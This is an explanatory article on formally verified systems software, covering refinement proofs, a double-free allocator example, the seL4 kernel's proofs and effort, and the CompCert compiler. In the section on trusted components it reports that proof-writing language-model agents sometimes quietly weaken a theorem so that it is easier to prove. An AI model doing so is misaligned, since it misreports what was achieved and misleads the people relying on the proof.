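# Verified systems software: what seL4, CompCert and verified storage took, and whether automated proof can scale the approach

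## What it means to prove a system correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. Systems software, which includes operating-system kernels, compilers, file systems and databases, is the layer on which other programs run. A fault in that layer can make every program above it fail, so researchers have tried to prove it correct since the 1970s. The best-known results are the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, and each took its team years of expert work. During 2025 and 2026, language models began to write proofs of the same kind within days or weeks. How far they can extend verification to ordinary software depends partly on what such a proof guarantees and what must still be trusted.

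### Testing and proof

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. A kernel is even harder to test exhaustively, because its response also depends on what earlier calls have left in memory and on when an interrupt arrives. A proof covers every case by reasoning about an arbitrary one, much as a geometer proves a fact about all triangles without measuring any. *Operating System Verification*, a survey by the seL4 researcher Klein, repeats the old adage that tests can show only the presence of bugs, while proofs can show their absence.

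Tests rest on assumptions too. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues give the example of a kernel that writes wrong entries into its page tables, which the processor uses to translate addresses. A test suite could exercise every decision on every path through the code and still miss the fault, because the fault is in the data.

Proving a program correct requires a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. A program is functionally correct if it behaves as its specification prescribes on every input and in every state. This is a much stronger property than freedom from crashes, because a file system could return the wrong file every time without crashing.

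### Refinement

The usual route to functional correctness is refinement, a proof that the specification allows everything the detailed program can do. Treat both as machines that move from state to state. Write a for a state of the specification, c for a state of the program, and R(a, c) for the claim that c represents a. The proof must then establish two conditions:

- Every starting state of the program represents some starting state of the specification.
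- Whenever R(a, c) holds and the program can step from c to c′, the specification can step from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds, and both steps return the same result to the caller.

These imply by induction that every run of the program, however long, has a matching run of the specification. Textbooks call this step-by-step argument forward simulation.

A specification can leave choices open for the program to settle. In Klein's example, the specification is to pick any element of a set, a more detailed description is to pick the smallest, and the code keeps the set as a sorted list and takes the first entry. The description and the code each permit less than the level above them, and each is correct with respect to that level.

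### A page allocator, proved and broken

A kernel hands out memory in fixed-size blocks called pages. Its allocator, which tracks unused pages, is small enough to prove correct on paper.

In the specification, the whole state is a set F of free pages. The operation alloc removes some page p from F and returns it; if F is empty, alloc returns null and changes nothing. free(p) adds p to F.

The program has no set. It keeps the address of one free page in a variable, head, and stores in each free page the address of the next, with null in the last:

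```
alloc():                    free(p):
    p = head                    next[p] = head
    if p != null:               head = p
        head = next[p]
    return p
```

R(F, c) means that following the addresses from head in program state c leads through distinct pages p1, p2, …, pn and then to null, and that F is exactly the set of those pages.

Suppose R(F, c) holds before a call to alloc. If head is null, the list has no pages and F is empty. The program returns null and leaves its state unchanged, as the specification requires, so R still holds. If head is not null, it is p1. The program returns p1 and moves head to the next entry, which leaves the list p2, …, pn. The specification may return any page in F, and p1 is in F, so it can also return p1 and move to F′ = F without p1. F′ is exactly the set of pages on the shortened list, because the pages were all different and so p1 does not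 appear again. The shortened list still ends in null and has no repeats, so R(F′, c′) holds. This completes the proof for alloc, for any number of pages in any order.

The argument relied on the list having no repeats and ending in null. Such a condition is an invariant if it holds at the start and every step of the program keeps it true. So free must keep it true too, but we can't prove that it does. After free(p) the list is p, p1, …, pn, which has no repeats only if p was not already on it, and nothing in the code ensures that.

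Suppose the list runs 3, 7, 9 and a caller frees page 3 a second time, an error called a double free. The program sets next[3] to the current head, which is 3. Page 3 now points to itself, pages 7 and 9 are lost, and every later call of alloc returns page 3. Two processes receive the same memory and can overwrite each other's data. The chain never reaches null, so no set F satisfies R. Tests that free each page only once would run every line of both functions and still pass.

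One repair is for the program to check for the error, which takes time on every call. The other is for the specification to forbid free(p) when p is already in F. Whoever verifies the kernel must then prove, at each place that calls free, that the page is in use. That may need an invariant such as "no page on the free list appears in any process's page table", which connects the allocator's proof to the memory-management code. Much of the work in a kernel proof is finding conditions like this one. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) lists the absence of double frees among the consequences of the invariants proved for xv6, a small Unix-like kernel.

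Once refinement holds, people can prove further properties of the short specification and know that they also hold for the code, but secrecy may not carry over. The allocator's specification lets alloc return any free page, so a program that returned a high-numbered page whenever another process's secret bit was 1 would satisfy it. An attacker could then read the bit from the page number. Klein warns that refinement does not always preserve non-interference, the property that one process's actions cannot affect what another observes.

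### Two families of tools

Proofs about real systems are many thousands of lines long, repetitive and detailed, so people make mistakes in them. Two kinds of tool catch these mistakes.

In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person writes the definitions and the theorem and then directs the proof. For the allocator, that means typing in R, telling the tool to split on whether head is null, and pointing it to a lemma about lists without repeats. The logic can express almost anything a specification needs, but the work takes an expert's time.

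To use an automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, the programmer annotates the program with what must hold before and after each function, plus an invariant for each loop. For a loop that counts the free pages, a suitable invariant is that the number of pages counted so far plus the number still to be counted equals the size of F. The tool turns the annotated code into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that tries to prove or refute them without guidance. In *Safe to the Last Instruction*, Yang and Hawblitzel used highly automated methods to check the safety of every assembly instruction in the Verve operating system, apart from its boot loader. Safety is a narrower property than functional correctness, which fits the general trade-off that a machine can do more of the work alone when the logic is less expressive. Klein and colleagues observe that even fully automatic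 provers need people to supply invariants or to rephrase a theorem until the solver can prove it.

The families also differ in how much of the tool people have to trust. Isabelle follows a design from the 1970s in which only a small core of functions, one for each basic rule of the logic, can create a theorem. The rest of the tool, including its proof search, has to go through that core, so a bug elsewhere may stop a user from proving something true but cannot produce a false theorem. Rocq provides similar protection by producing a complete proof object that a separate small checker can examine. Solvers and the translators that feed them mostly have no such core, so users rely on careful engineering. Klein thought the danger modest in practice, since most prover bugs block true theorems, and users usually notice the bugs that allow false ones because hard goals suddenly become easy.

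### What remains to be trusted

When a small checker can check a proof, it no longer matters who wrote it. Certification authorities examine how a company developed its software and who worked on it, but Klein pointed out that checking a proof requires only the proof and the formal specification. The same reasoning now applies to proofs written by agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools. The agent writes a proof, runs the checker, reads the error messages and tries again. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the CertiRocq compiler, describes such a loop running overnight without supervision. The essay also warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The checker will accept the weaker theorem because it is true, so somebody still has to read the theorem's statement, even if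 nobody reads the proof.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for the theorem to hold of the real system. For the xv6 proof of Kaashoek and Zeldovich, it consists of the Rocq checker and a model of the machine, including its processor cores, shared memory and devices. It excludes the compiler because the theorem is about the bytes the compiler produced. A proof about C source code normally has to trust the compiler, along with any assembly code that the proof skips. For the little allocator, the base would include the boot code that builds the first list, unless someone also proves the starting condition.

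The specification is also part of the base, and it is easy to get wrong. Klein gives the example of swapping "for every x there is a y" with "there is a y for every x". For the allocator, the first might require that each request gets some page, and the second that one page serves all requests. The broken allocator that returns page 3 forever would meet the second. A theorem can also be vacuous, meaning true but useless, for instance because its assumptions never hold in practice. Refinement as defined above can hold vacuously, because a program that never completes a step never breaks the step condition. The xv6 theorem likewise restricts what the system may print without requiring it to print anything, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich point to a test run in an emulator, which does produce output.

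### The objection of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail. They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, rework it, generalise it and use it, and find errors along the way. Heawood, for example, found the flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture after it had stood for eleven years. They wrote that "nobody is ever going to read" a typical program proof, because such proofs are long and involved but shallow.

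They also imagined automated verification. A programmer feeds a 300-line input/output package into a verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought the programmer would still not know how dependable the program was, or what would happen outside its limits. They also thought the message would never appear, because any large enough human artefact is imperfect.

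Thirty years later, *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) collected the replies. Maurer had answered in 1979 that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. Harrison had since remarked that computers are very good at checking whether a text obeys formal rules. Harrison's point seems to settle the objection that nobody reads the proofs, because the reader's job was to catch invalid steps, and a small checker does that more reliably than a referee could.

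Other parts of the paper have held up better. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that turning an informal wish into a formal specification is itself an informal step, which no checker can certify. Maurer accepted this when he split correctness into two steps, showing that the program meets its specification and showing that the specification meets the users' expectations. He held that neither was valid without the other. De Millo and colleagues also complained that real specifications are immense and change daily, and they saw no reason why proving a modified program should be easier than proving the original. That objection is about how much work proof takes, and mechanical checking alone does not refute it.

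### The first attempts

As the critics noted, nobody had verified a working system by 1979. The most serious attempt was UCLA Secure Unix, whose kernel ran on PDP-11/45 computers. According to Klein, its team put in four to five person-years (one is a person's full-time work for a year) and used what people now call refinement, with three levels of specification above the Pascal code. They finished about 90 per cent of the specifications and about 20 per cent of the code proofs, which they found painful and tedious. They were surprised by how closely the kernel's data structures depended on one another. Even so, writing the specifications exposed significant security errors. The Provably Secure Operating System at SRI was more ambitious, with 17 layers, the bottom six of them in hardware. Its design began in 1973, according to *PSOS Revisited* (Neumann and Feiertag, 2003). Its designers carried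 out only a few simple illustrative proofs.

In Klein's judgement, Kit was the first kernel that deserved to be called "formally verified". Bevier proved it correct at the level of machine code, using the Boyer-Moore theorem prover (*Kit*, 1988). The kernel had 620 lines of assembler source and could schedule a fixed number of tasks, pass one-word messages between them, respond to program errors and exchange characters with devices. It had no file system or shared memory and could not create new processes. The proof uses a function that maps each state of the real machine to a state of an abstract kernel. The main theorem is that, for any sequence of outside events at the abstract level, there is a sequence at the machine level after which the two states correspond. The quantifiers run in the opposite direction from those in the refinement condition above, but both conditions link two state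 machines.

Proving code correct still left the compiler and the processor to be trusted. *Toward Verified Execution Environments* (Bevier, Hunt and Young, 1987) had already called this gap considerable. Their answer was the CLI stack, named after the Texas company Computational Logic, Inc. It joined Kit to a verified processor design, a verified assembler and a verified compiler for a small language related to Pascal. The ACL2 theorem prover's manual describes what followed in its entry on the 1989 *Special Issue on System Verification* by Bevier, Hunt, Moore and Young. No manufacturer could have built the original processor, partly because single gates drove unrealistically many others. Hunt and Brock therefore designed and verified a new one, the FM9001, which was made into a physical chip. Wilding then wrote and verified a very small program that plays the game of Nim. Strikingly, the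 chip, the assembler and the program all worked the first time, although nobody had tested any of them in the conventional way.

More than a decade passed before anyone tried again on a large scale. Verisoft, which began in Germany in 2003 with EUR 14.8 million of public money, aimed to link proofs of every layer of a system, from the processor's gates up to applications. Klein reports an estimated 30 person-years of work on the public part of the project, with roughly 75 per cent of the proofs machine-checked when he wrote. The processor existed in silicon but had few users. The seL4 team worked in the same years with much of the same proof technology, but started from a kernel meant for commercial use and at first assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct.

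## Project report: the seL4 kernel

Researchers at NICTA, then Australia's national information technology research centre, and the University of New South Wales designed seL4 and proved it correct between April 2005 and July 2009. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they finished on 29 July 2009, when they eliminated the last "sorry", the word that stands in for a missing proof in Isabelle. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the work, including the proofs the team added later.

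### A kernel small enough to prove

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing protects the rest of the machine from its mistakes. Mainstream operating systems run device drivers, file systems and networking code in that mode too. A microkernel keeps only the mechanisms that unprivileged programs cannot safely provide for themselves, and leaves everything else to those programs. seL4 belongs to a family of microkernels called L4. It provides threads, address spaces, a way for processes to send each other messages, and little more. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, put mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines.

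Programs on seL4 act through capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and carries the holder's rights to it. In the version described in 2014, five of the six system calls require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor.

seL4 was hard to verify despite its small size, because its functions call one another so densely that the team could not split it into modules and verify each in isolation. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein, the project's leader, expected application code to suit large-scale proof better, because microkernels lack modularity and strong internal abstractions.

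### From Haskell to C

Kernel developers usually work up from the hardware, because speed depends on it, while people who write proofs prefer to work down from a simple model. The team compromised by working in Haskell, a functional programming language that the developers could use and a tool could translate into Isabelle's logic.

The developers wrote a prototype of the whole kernel in Haskell and connected it to a hardware simulator. A compiled program ran in the simulator until it made a system call. The Haskell code then computed the result, and the program continued as if a real kernel had handled the call. This let the developers test the design on real programs, including part of an embedded operating system called Iguana.

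The translator turned the 5,700 lines of Haskell into an executable specification, which fixes the algorithms and data structures. Meanwhile the verification team wrote a shorter abstract specification by hand, in 4,900 lines of Isabelle. It describes what each system call does, down to the binary format of its arguments, but not how the kernel does it.

Finally, the developers rewrote the kernel in C, also by hand. They could not ship the Haskell version because Haskell programs need a runtime system that is much bigger than seL4 and whose garbage collection is unsuitable for real-time use. Automatic translation into C would have made the proof easier but lost most opportunities to tune the code for speed. The first C version took three weeks.

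The final theorem connects the abstract specification to the C code, so nobody has to trust the Haskell or the translations from it. An error in any of these either blocks the proof or leaves the theorem valid.

The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, shows how the levels differ. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches queues of threads from the highest priority to the lowest, takes the first thread that can run, and removes from the queue any that cannot. The queues repeat information already in the threads' own records, so the team had to prove that the two always agree. The C code does the same job with pointers, arrays and status bits packed into machine words.

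### The two refinement proofs

Write M_A, M_E and M_C for the state machines given by the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code. Using forward simulation, the team proved two theorems in Isabelle:

- M_E refines M_A.
- M_C refines M_E.

Together they imply that M_C refines M_A, so the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

Each machine also includes the programs that run on the kernel. The team assumed that these programs can change any memory they have access to in any way, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs too. Nearly all the difficulty of the proof lies in the kernel's steps, which occur when a program makes a system call or causes a fault, or when a device raises an interrupt.

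The team worked through the proofs function by function. Most C functions have a counterpart in both specifications, and the proof shows that matching pieces of code have matching effects if certain conditions hold at the start, and that no piece fails. In C, failure includes accessing an invalid address or breaking the rules of the language, so the theorem excludes buffer overflows, null-pointer accesses and crashes. The team also proved that every system call finishes and returns to the program, which rules out one trivial way for a kernel to meet its specification: never completing a step.

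The verification required a definition of what C code means. The team modelled memory as a function from addresses to bytes and built C's types on top, because kernel code often ignores those types. The developers also gave up taking the address of a local variable, calling functions through pointers, and using goto.

Comparing the two specifications took about a fifth of the effort in the first refinement proof. The rest went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them across the different levels. Some are simple, such as the rule that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Others connect distant parts of the system, such as the rule that if a capability to reply to a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

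Several of the hardest invariants concern the reuse of memory, which is also where the small page allocator failed. Before seL4 reuses a block, it must be sure that nothing still refers to the block's old contents. Searching the whole system each time would be slow. Instead, the kernel keeps a tree that records which capability each capability came from, and it checks only whether the block's own capability has children in that tree. The argument that this quick check is enough runs roughly as follows:

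1. Suppose the block's capability has no children.
2. By one invariant, any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's capability. So there are no capabilities to objects in the block.
3. By another, every object that holds references to other objects has a capability to it somewhere. So the objects in the block hold no references.
4. By a third, if object x refers to object y, then y holds references that lead back to x, directly or indirectly. So nothing refers to the objects in the block, and the kernel can safely reuse it.

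The team also had to prove that deleting an object preserves these invariants, and that everything else the kernel does preserves them too.

### Designing the kernel for proof

The designers removed as many ways to interrupt or abandon an operation as they could, because each one adds cases in which every invariant must hold.

Concurrency was the biggest worry. If other code can run between two kernel steps, A and B, then A must leave the system in a state that works for all of that code, and all of that code must leave it in a state that works for B. The verified kernel avoids most of this problem by running on a single processor core and never switching threads in the middle of its own work.

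The kernel also keeps interrupts disabled while it runs. A few operations, such as deleting an object, can take too long for that, so they contain points where the kernel looks for a pending interrupt. If it finds one, it leaves the operation, handles the interrupt as a new event, and then restarts the system call, repeating all its checks. A half-finished deletion records its progress in the object or in the last capability to it, so the kernel's data are consistent at every such point.

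The designers moved memory management out of the kernel and into user programs. At start-up, the kernel hands all free memory to the first process, in blocks called untyped memory. A program that wants a new thread gives the kernel part of its own untyped memory to hold the thread's records. The kernel checks that the new object fits inside the block and overlaps nothing else, but user programs decide how to divide the memory. Because the kernel allocates no memory on its own, it cannot run out, and most system calls cannot fail for lack of memory. Device drivers also run as user programs, except for a simple timer driver.

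Most system calls have two phases. The kernel first checks the arguments and permissions without changing anything, then carries out the request, which can no longer fail. The kernel therefore never has to undo a partly completed operation in these calls, and the proof doesn't have to show that it would do so correctly.

These choices did not make seL4 slow, whereas the simplifications that UCLA Secure Unix needed for its proof had made that kernel about ten times slower. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that sending a one-way message took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for OKL4, another L4 kernel, which used hand-written assembler for this operation. The comparison slightly overstated the verified kernel's speed, because the 224-cycle result relied on optimised C code that had not yet been verified. One experienced engineer later verified such a fast path for messages,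 287 lines long, in about five person-months.

### What the 2009 theorem left out

The proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. The other 1,200 lines boot the kernel. Because they are unverified, people have to trust that the kernel starts in a state that satisfies its invariants, which is the first of the two conditions for refinement.

The team also assumed that several other things were correct:

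- the C compiler, and the team's own model of what C code means;
- the 600 lines of assembler, including the code that saves and restores registers when the processor moves between programs;
- the instructions that clear the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations;
- the hardware.

The seL4 team treated the kernel's own use of virtual memory less strictly than the rest. They argued informally that memory always appears to the kernel as one consistent flat space, and supported this with some machine-checked invariants. The version for Intel's x86 processors had no proof.

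The theorem also did not show whether the abstract specification described a secure system. The team had proved some security properties of a simplified model of seL4's access control, but had not yet connected that model to the code. In a shorter version of the paper for a wider readership, also called *seL4* (2010), they told would-be attackers to look at the assumptions.

### Checking the machine code

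Trusting the compiler was a large assumption, since GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The team first tried replacing it with the verified compiler CompCert. CompCert compiled seL4 after minor changes, but the resulting kernel crashed because the linker scripts relied on GCC-specific behavior. That was easy to fix. A more serious problem was that seL4 converts integers into pointers when it handles page tables, which strict C forbids. As the team understood CompCert's theorem, it applies only to programs that obey the C standard, so it would have guaranteed nothing about seL4.

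They then checked what GCC had produced instead, which is called translation validation. A tool first translates each compiled function into logic and proves the translation correct. It relies on a model of the Arm instruction set that researchers in Cambridge had tested extensively against real chips. Other tools convert both this version of the function and the C version into graphs of the paths that execution can take. Two automatic solvers then try to prove that the machine code does only what the C code allows, using induction for loops. The solvers can use invariants from the earlier proof, so the method works even where the kernel deliberately breaks the C standard.

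By 2014 the check succeeded for every function in the original proof when GCC optimised lightly, and for 214 of 266 functions at the stronger setting the team normally used. The lighter setting typically made system calls 15 to 25 per cent slower. The team found no real compiler bugs, only small disagreements about what certain C code means. Relying on this result means trusting the checking tool and the two solvers, which Klein and colleagues considered a huge improvement on trusting GCC.

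### Proving that the kernel enforces security

Next, the team proved that the abstract specification has the security properties people want from a kernel. Because the C code refines this specification, most of these properties also hold for the code without further work.

The proofs start from a policy. Its authors sort everything in the system into groups, for instance one for each application, and state what each group may do to the others, such as write to their memory or send them messages. Two theorems use the policy:

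- Authority confinement means that if the capabilities in the system grant nothing beyond the policy now, they will grant nothing beyond it after the next system call.
- Integrity means that a system call made by one group changes only what the policy allows that group to change.

Authority confinement fails for some policies, such as one that lets an application pass its capabilities to another application. The theorem therefore applies only to policies that don't allow this between groups. Both proofs together took 7.4 person-months. The team thought proving the same properties directly about the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

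Confidentiality was harder to prove, because reading a secret doesn't change it. The proof must compare two runs of the system that differ only in the secret and show that an observer sees the same thing in both. Refinement can lose this property when the specification leaves choices open, as the page allocator's did. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing the visible choices from the abstract specification and repairing the proofs that depended on it. They spent another 1.8 changing the scheduler, whose decisions could otherwise carry information between all parts of the system. The confidentiality proofs themselves took 20.4 person-months.

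The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that the guarantee holds only between groups of threads that the scheduler keeps in separate time slots. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that created seL4, it covers leaks through data stored in the kernel but not through timing.

All these security theorems also assume that the system is configured correctly. The team therefore designed capDL, a language for listing which capabilities each program should hold, and verified a program that reads such a list at start-up and configures the system to match.

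### What is proved in 2026

Each type of processor needs some kernel code of its own, so the proofs must be adapted to each type. In early 2025, the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* listed 32-bit Arm as having the most complete set of proofs and 64-bit Arm as still in progress. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, narrowed the gap in 2026 by completing the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, as it announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

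Proofcraft also proved the functional correctness of the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V, an open processor design. This version can limit how much processor time each task uses, so a car, for example, can run safety-critical and less important software on the same chip. It changes much of the kernel, and the seL4 Foundation called it the largest new feature. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

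The table below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, these announcements, and the Trustworthy Systems (2021) announcement of the RISC-V security proofs. A dash means that none of these sources reports such a proof.

| Version of seL4 | C code meets the specification | Machine code matches the C | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
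| 32-bit Arm, running virtual machines | Proved | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | – | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | – | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Proved | – | – |

Even these entries apply only to particular boards and settings. The x86 proof, for instance, excludes the fast path for messages. No version has a proof of the boot code or of the hardware unit that controls devices' access to memory. No proof yet covers a kernel running on several cores, although Heiser reported that work on one such design was in progress.

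### Size and effort

The proof finished in 2009 had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for each of the 7,500 verified lines of code. The first refinement proof took up 110,000 lines and the second 55,000, with the rest in libraries, general frameworks and generated proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the printed length at roughly 3,500 pages. Klein wrote that nobody on the team could keep the whole proof in their head. The proof has grown with the kernel, to 480,000 lines including specifications by 2014 and well over a million by 2026.

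Published figures for the effort range from 11 to 25 person-years. Most of the differences disappear once the work is divided up as Klein and colleagues did in 2014:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing, documenting, writing and testing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Preparing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| First refinement proof | 8 |
| Second refinement proof | 3 |
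| Total | 22.7 |

The figure of 11 counts only the two refinement proofs. The team usually quoted "about 20" for the whole proof, which includes the tools and libraries. Adding the specifications brings the total to 20.5, and the figure of about 22 in other accounts also includes the kernel itself.

The figure of 25 person-years is older and less clearly defined. Klein used it for all parts of the project, including exploratory work and models that the team later abandoned. Trustworthy Systems also includes the kernel's design and programming. The abandoned work accounts for about two person-years if both descriptions are right, or more than four if Klein meant verification alone. Toby (2015), a member of the NICTA group, told the seL4 mailing list that people had often quoted the raw total of 25 around 2012, and that the 2014 paper should now be the authority.

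Even the 2014 figures for this first stage are rough, conservative estimates. The team tracked hours weekly only for some of the later work. That later work, on the fast path, security, machine code and capDL, added about 8.5 person-years.

The team estimated in 2009 that verifying a similar new kernel with the same methods would take six person-years, or eight including the kernel itself, and it repeated those figures in 2014. Between those dates, Klein gave a more cautious estimate of ten person-years, "maybe 8", for the same team using its existing tools. The saving is plausible because nobody would have to spend another nine person-years building the tools. But these forecasts came from the people who had just built them, and a new team would first have to learn to use them.

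### Bugs found on the way

The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of them corrected errors in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. Typical errors were missing checks on input that programs passed to the kernel, and side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation. Typos were also common, even though the developers had tested the executable specification fairly well by running programs on the Haskell prototype.

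By the time the team began the proof about the C code, students had used the kernel in their projects and developers were adapting it for x86. This use and testing had exposed 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof then exposed another 144. A kernel that people are already running can therefore still contain many bugs. The two numbers are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, however, because the first 16 bugs came from ordinary early use rather than a determined search.

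Most of the 144 bugs were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update. None was a deep flaw in an algorithm, since the first proof had already checked the design. Even so, many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. One bug involved the Arm interrupt controller, which returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code tested for that value, but one place tested for null instead.

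The security proofs revealed many channels through which information could flow between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team did not regard these as faults in the code. Apart from the new scheduler and one minor simplification, they left the C code unchanged. For the remaining channels, they added conditions to the theorem on how a system must be configured.

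## Project report: the CompCert compiler

CompCert's developers proved a C compiler correct for every program it accepts, whereas the seL4 team checked what GCC produced for one program. Xavier Leroy started the project around 2005 at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. The team wrote the compiler from scratch, together with its proof.

### How a compiler can undo a proof

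People who verify software usually reason about its source code, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. A compiler can silently turn a correct program into incorrect machine code, an error called miscompilation. The theorems proved about the source code are still true, but they may not hold for the machine code.

*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) describes a fault in GCC that users first reported in 2000. A short program computes 0.012 + 1.0 twice and compares the results. C requires the compiler to round each result when the program assigns it to a variable. GCC's optimised code left one result unrounded in an 80-bit register, so the program found them unequal. The same fault made a number-reading function in the web language PHP run forever on some inputs, which caused denial of service on many websites.

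Leroy considered compiler bugs negligible for ordinary software, because the programs contain far more bugs of their own. Compiler bugs matter more in aircraft controls and similar systems, where developers may have proved properties of the source. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy describes developers who turn off all optimisations and then review the assembly code by hand.

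### What the theorem guarantees

CompCert's theorem is about semantic preservation, the property that compiled code behaves as the source program prescribes. A program's behaviour consists of whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, and its inputs and outputs, such as system calls and accesses to device memory. A program goes wrong when it does something with no defined meaning, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array.

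Write S for the source program and T for the compiled code. The theorem is:

- If the compiler turns S into T without reporting an error, and S can never go wrong, then every behaviour of T is also a behaviour of S.

This is refinement, with the source program as the specification, so if every behaviour of S meets some requirement, every behaviour of T does too. The theorem doesn't require T to have every behaviour of S, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In *CompCert*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a program that adds the results of two functions, the first of which prints "f" and the second "g". C allows either order, but CompCert always calls the second function first, so the compiled program always prints "gf".

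The theorem does not guarantee that compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy treats successful compilation as a matter of compiler quality, to be established by testing.

The theorem also gives no useful guarantee about a source program that can go wrong. If a program writes to the third element of a two-element array, the compiled code might write to unused memory and finish normally. It might instead overwrite the function's return address and jump somewhere unpredictable. Or the compiler might delete the write because nothing reads the array. The theorem permits all of these, so somebody has to show separately that the source has no undefined behaviour. This was the seL4 team's difficulty with CompCert. CompCert does define some operations that the C standard leaves undefined, such as signed additions that overflow.

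Running time is not part of a behaviour either. A cryptographic routine may be written so that its branches and memory accesses don't depend on a secret key, but a correct compiler could still introduce such a dependence. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2023) describes a separate project that extended CompCert and proved that the extended compiler preserves this independence too.

### A chain of small translations

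CompCert translates C into assembly language in many small passes. CompCert (2025), the annotated source of version 3.16, lists 20 verified passes and ten languages:

| Translation | What the passes do |
|---|---|
| CompCert C to Clight | Fix the order of evaluation and move side effects out of expressions; then take simple local variables out of memory |
| Clight to C#minor | Simplify loops and spell out operations that depend on types |
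| C#minor to Cminor | Place the remaining local variables on the stack |
| Cminor to CminorSel | Choose operations that the processor offers |
| CminorSel to RTL | Turn the code into a graph of simple instructions, with unlimited registers |
| RTL to RTL | Seven passes, mostly optimisations |
| RTL to LTL | Assign real registers or stack slots |
| LTL to Linear | Shorten chains of jumps and turn the graph into a list |
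| Linear to Mach | Tidy the list and lay out the stack |
| Mach to Asm | Produce assembly code |

Each language has a formal semantics, which defines the states a program can be in and the steps it can take. Each pass has a proof that it preserves behaviour. These proofs combine into one theorem about the whole chain, as seL4's two refinement proofs do. If any pass reports an error, compilation fails.

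According to Leroy, CompCert's compilation techniques come from textbooks of the early 1990s, and only the number of intermediate languages is unusual. Several of these languages differ very little from their neighbours. Blazy said in an interview with Kamburjan (*On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation*, 2024) that this surprises compiler writers but makes the proofs easier to divide up and maintain.

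Most of CompCert's proofs start with a step of the source program and show that the compiled code can match it, which is the opposite direction from the kernel proofs. CompCert's developers call this forward simulation, a term the kernel proofs use for the other direction. Starting from the source is easier because one source statement often becomes several instructions, and starting from an instruction in the middle would require first working out which statement it belonged to.

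Such a simulation proof shows that T can do what S does, but T might also have behaviours that S lacks. Assembly code is deterministic, so T has only one behaviour for given inputs, and the proof shows that it matches S. C is not deterministic, so the pass that fixes the order of evaluation needs a proof in the harder direction.

### One pass on a three-line program

Constant propagation is the optimisation that replaces calculations whose results the compiler can work out in advance. Here it is on three instructions, where the program receives n from outside:

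```
before                 after
1: x = 4               1: x = 4
2: y = x + 2           2: y = 6
3: z = y * n           3: z = 6 * n
```

The pass first records the known values of variables before each line. Before line 1 there are none. Before line 2 the record contains x = 4, and before line 3 it also contains y = 6. It never contains a value for n. The pass then rewrites each line using these values. If nothing else reads x and y, a later pass can delete lines 1 and 2.

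Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, proves this pass correct with a relation between states of the two programs. Two states match if:

- both programs are at the same line;
- all variables and memory have the same contents in both;
- those contents agree with the facts recorded for that line.

Suppose the programs are in matching states at line 2, so x has its recorded value, 4. The original program computes 4 + 2 and puts 6 in y, and the new one puts 6 there directly. Both are now at line 3 with equal variables, and y has its recorded value, so the states match again. At line 3, the original program multiplies y by n and the new one multiplies 6 by n. The results are equal because y is 6.

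The real proof covers every program at once. It goes through every operation in the language and shows that if the inputs agree with the recorded facts, the result does too. It also shows that each rewritten operation computes the same value as the original. Leroy calls these case analyses "large but straightforward".

Where two paths through a program meet, the analysis may keep only facts that hold on both. It solves a system of conditions that expresses this rule, but nobody had to prove that it finds the best solution, because the theorem requires only that the facts be true. If the analysis stops without a solution, the compiler assumes no facts and leaves the code unchanged.

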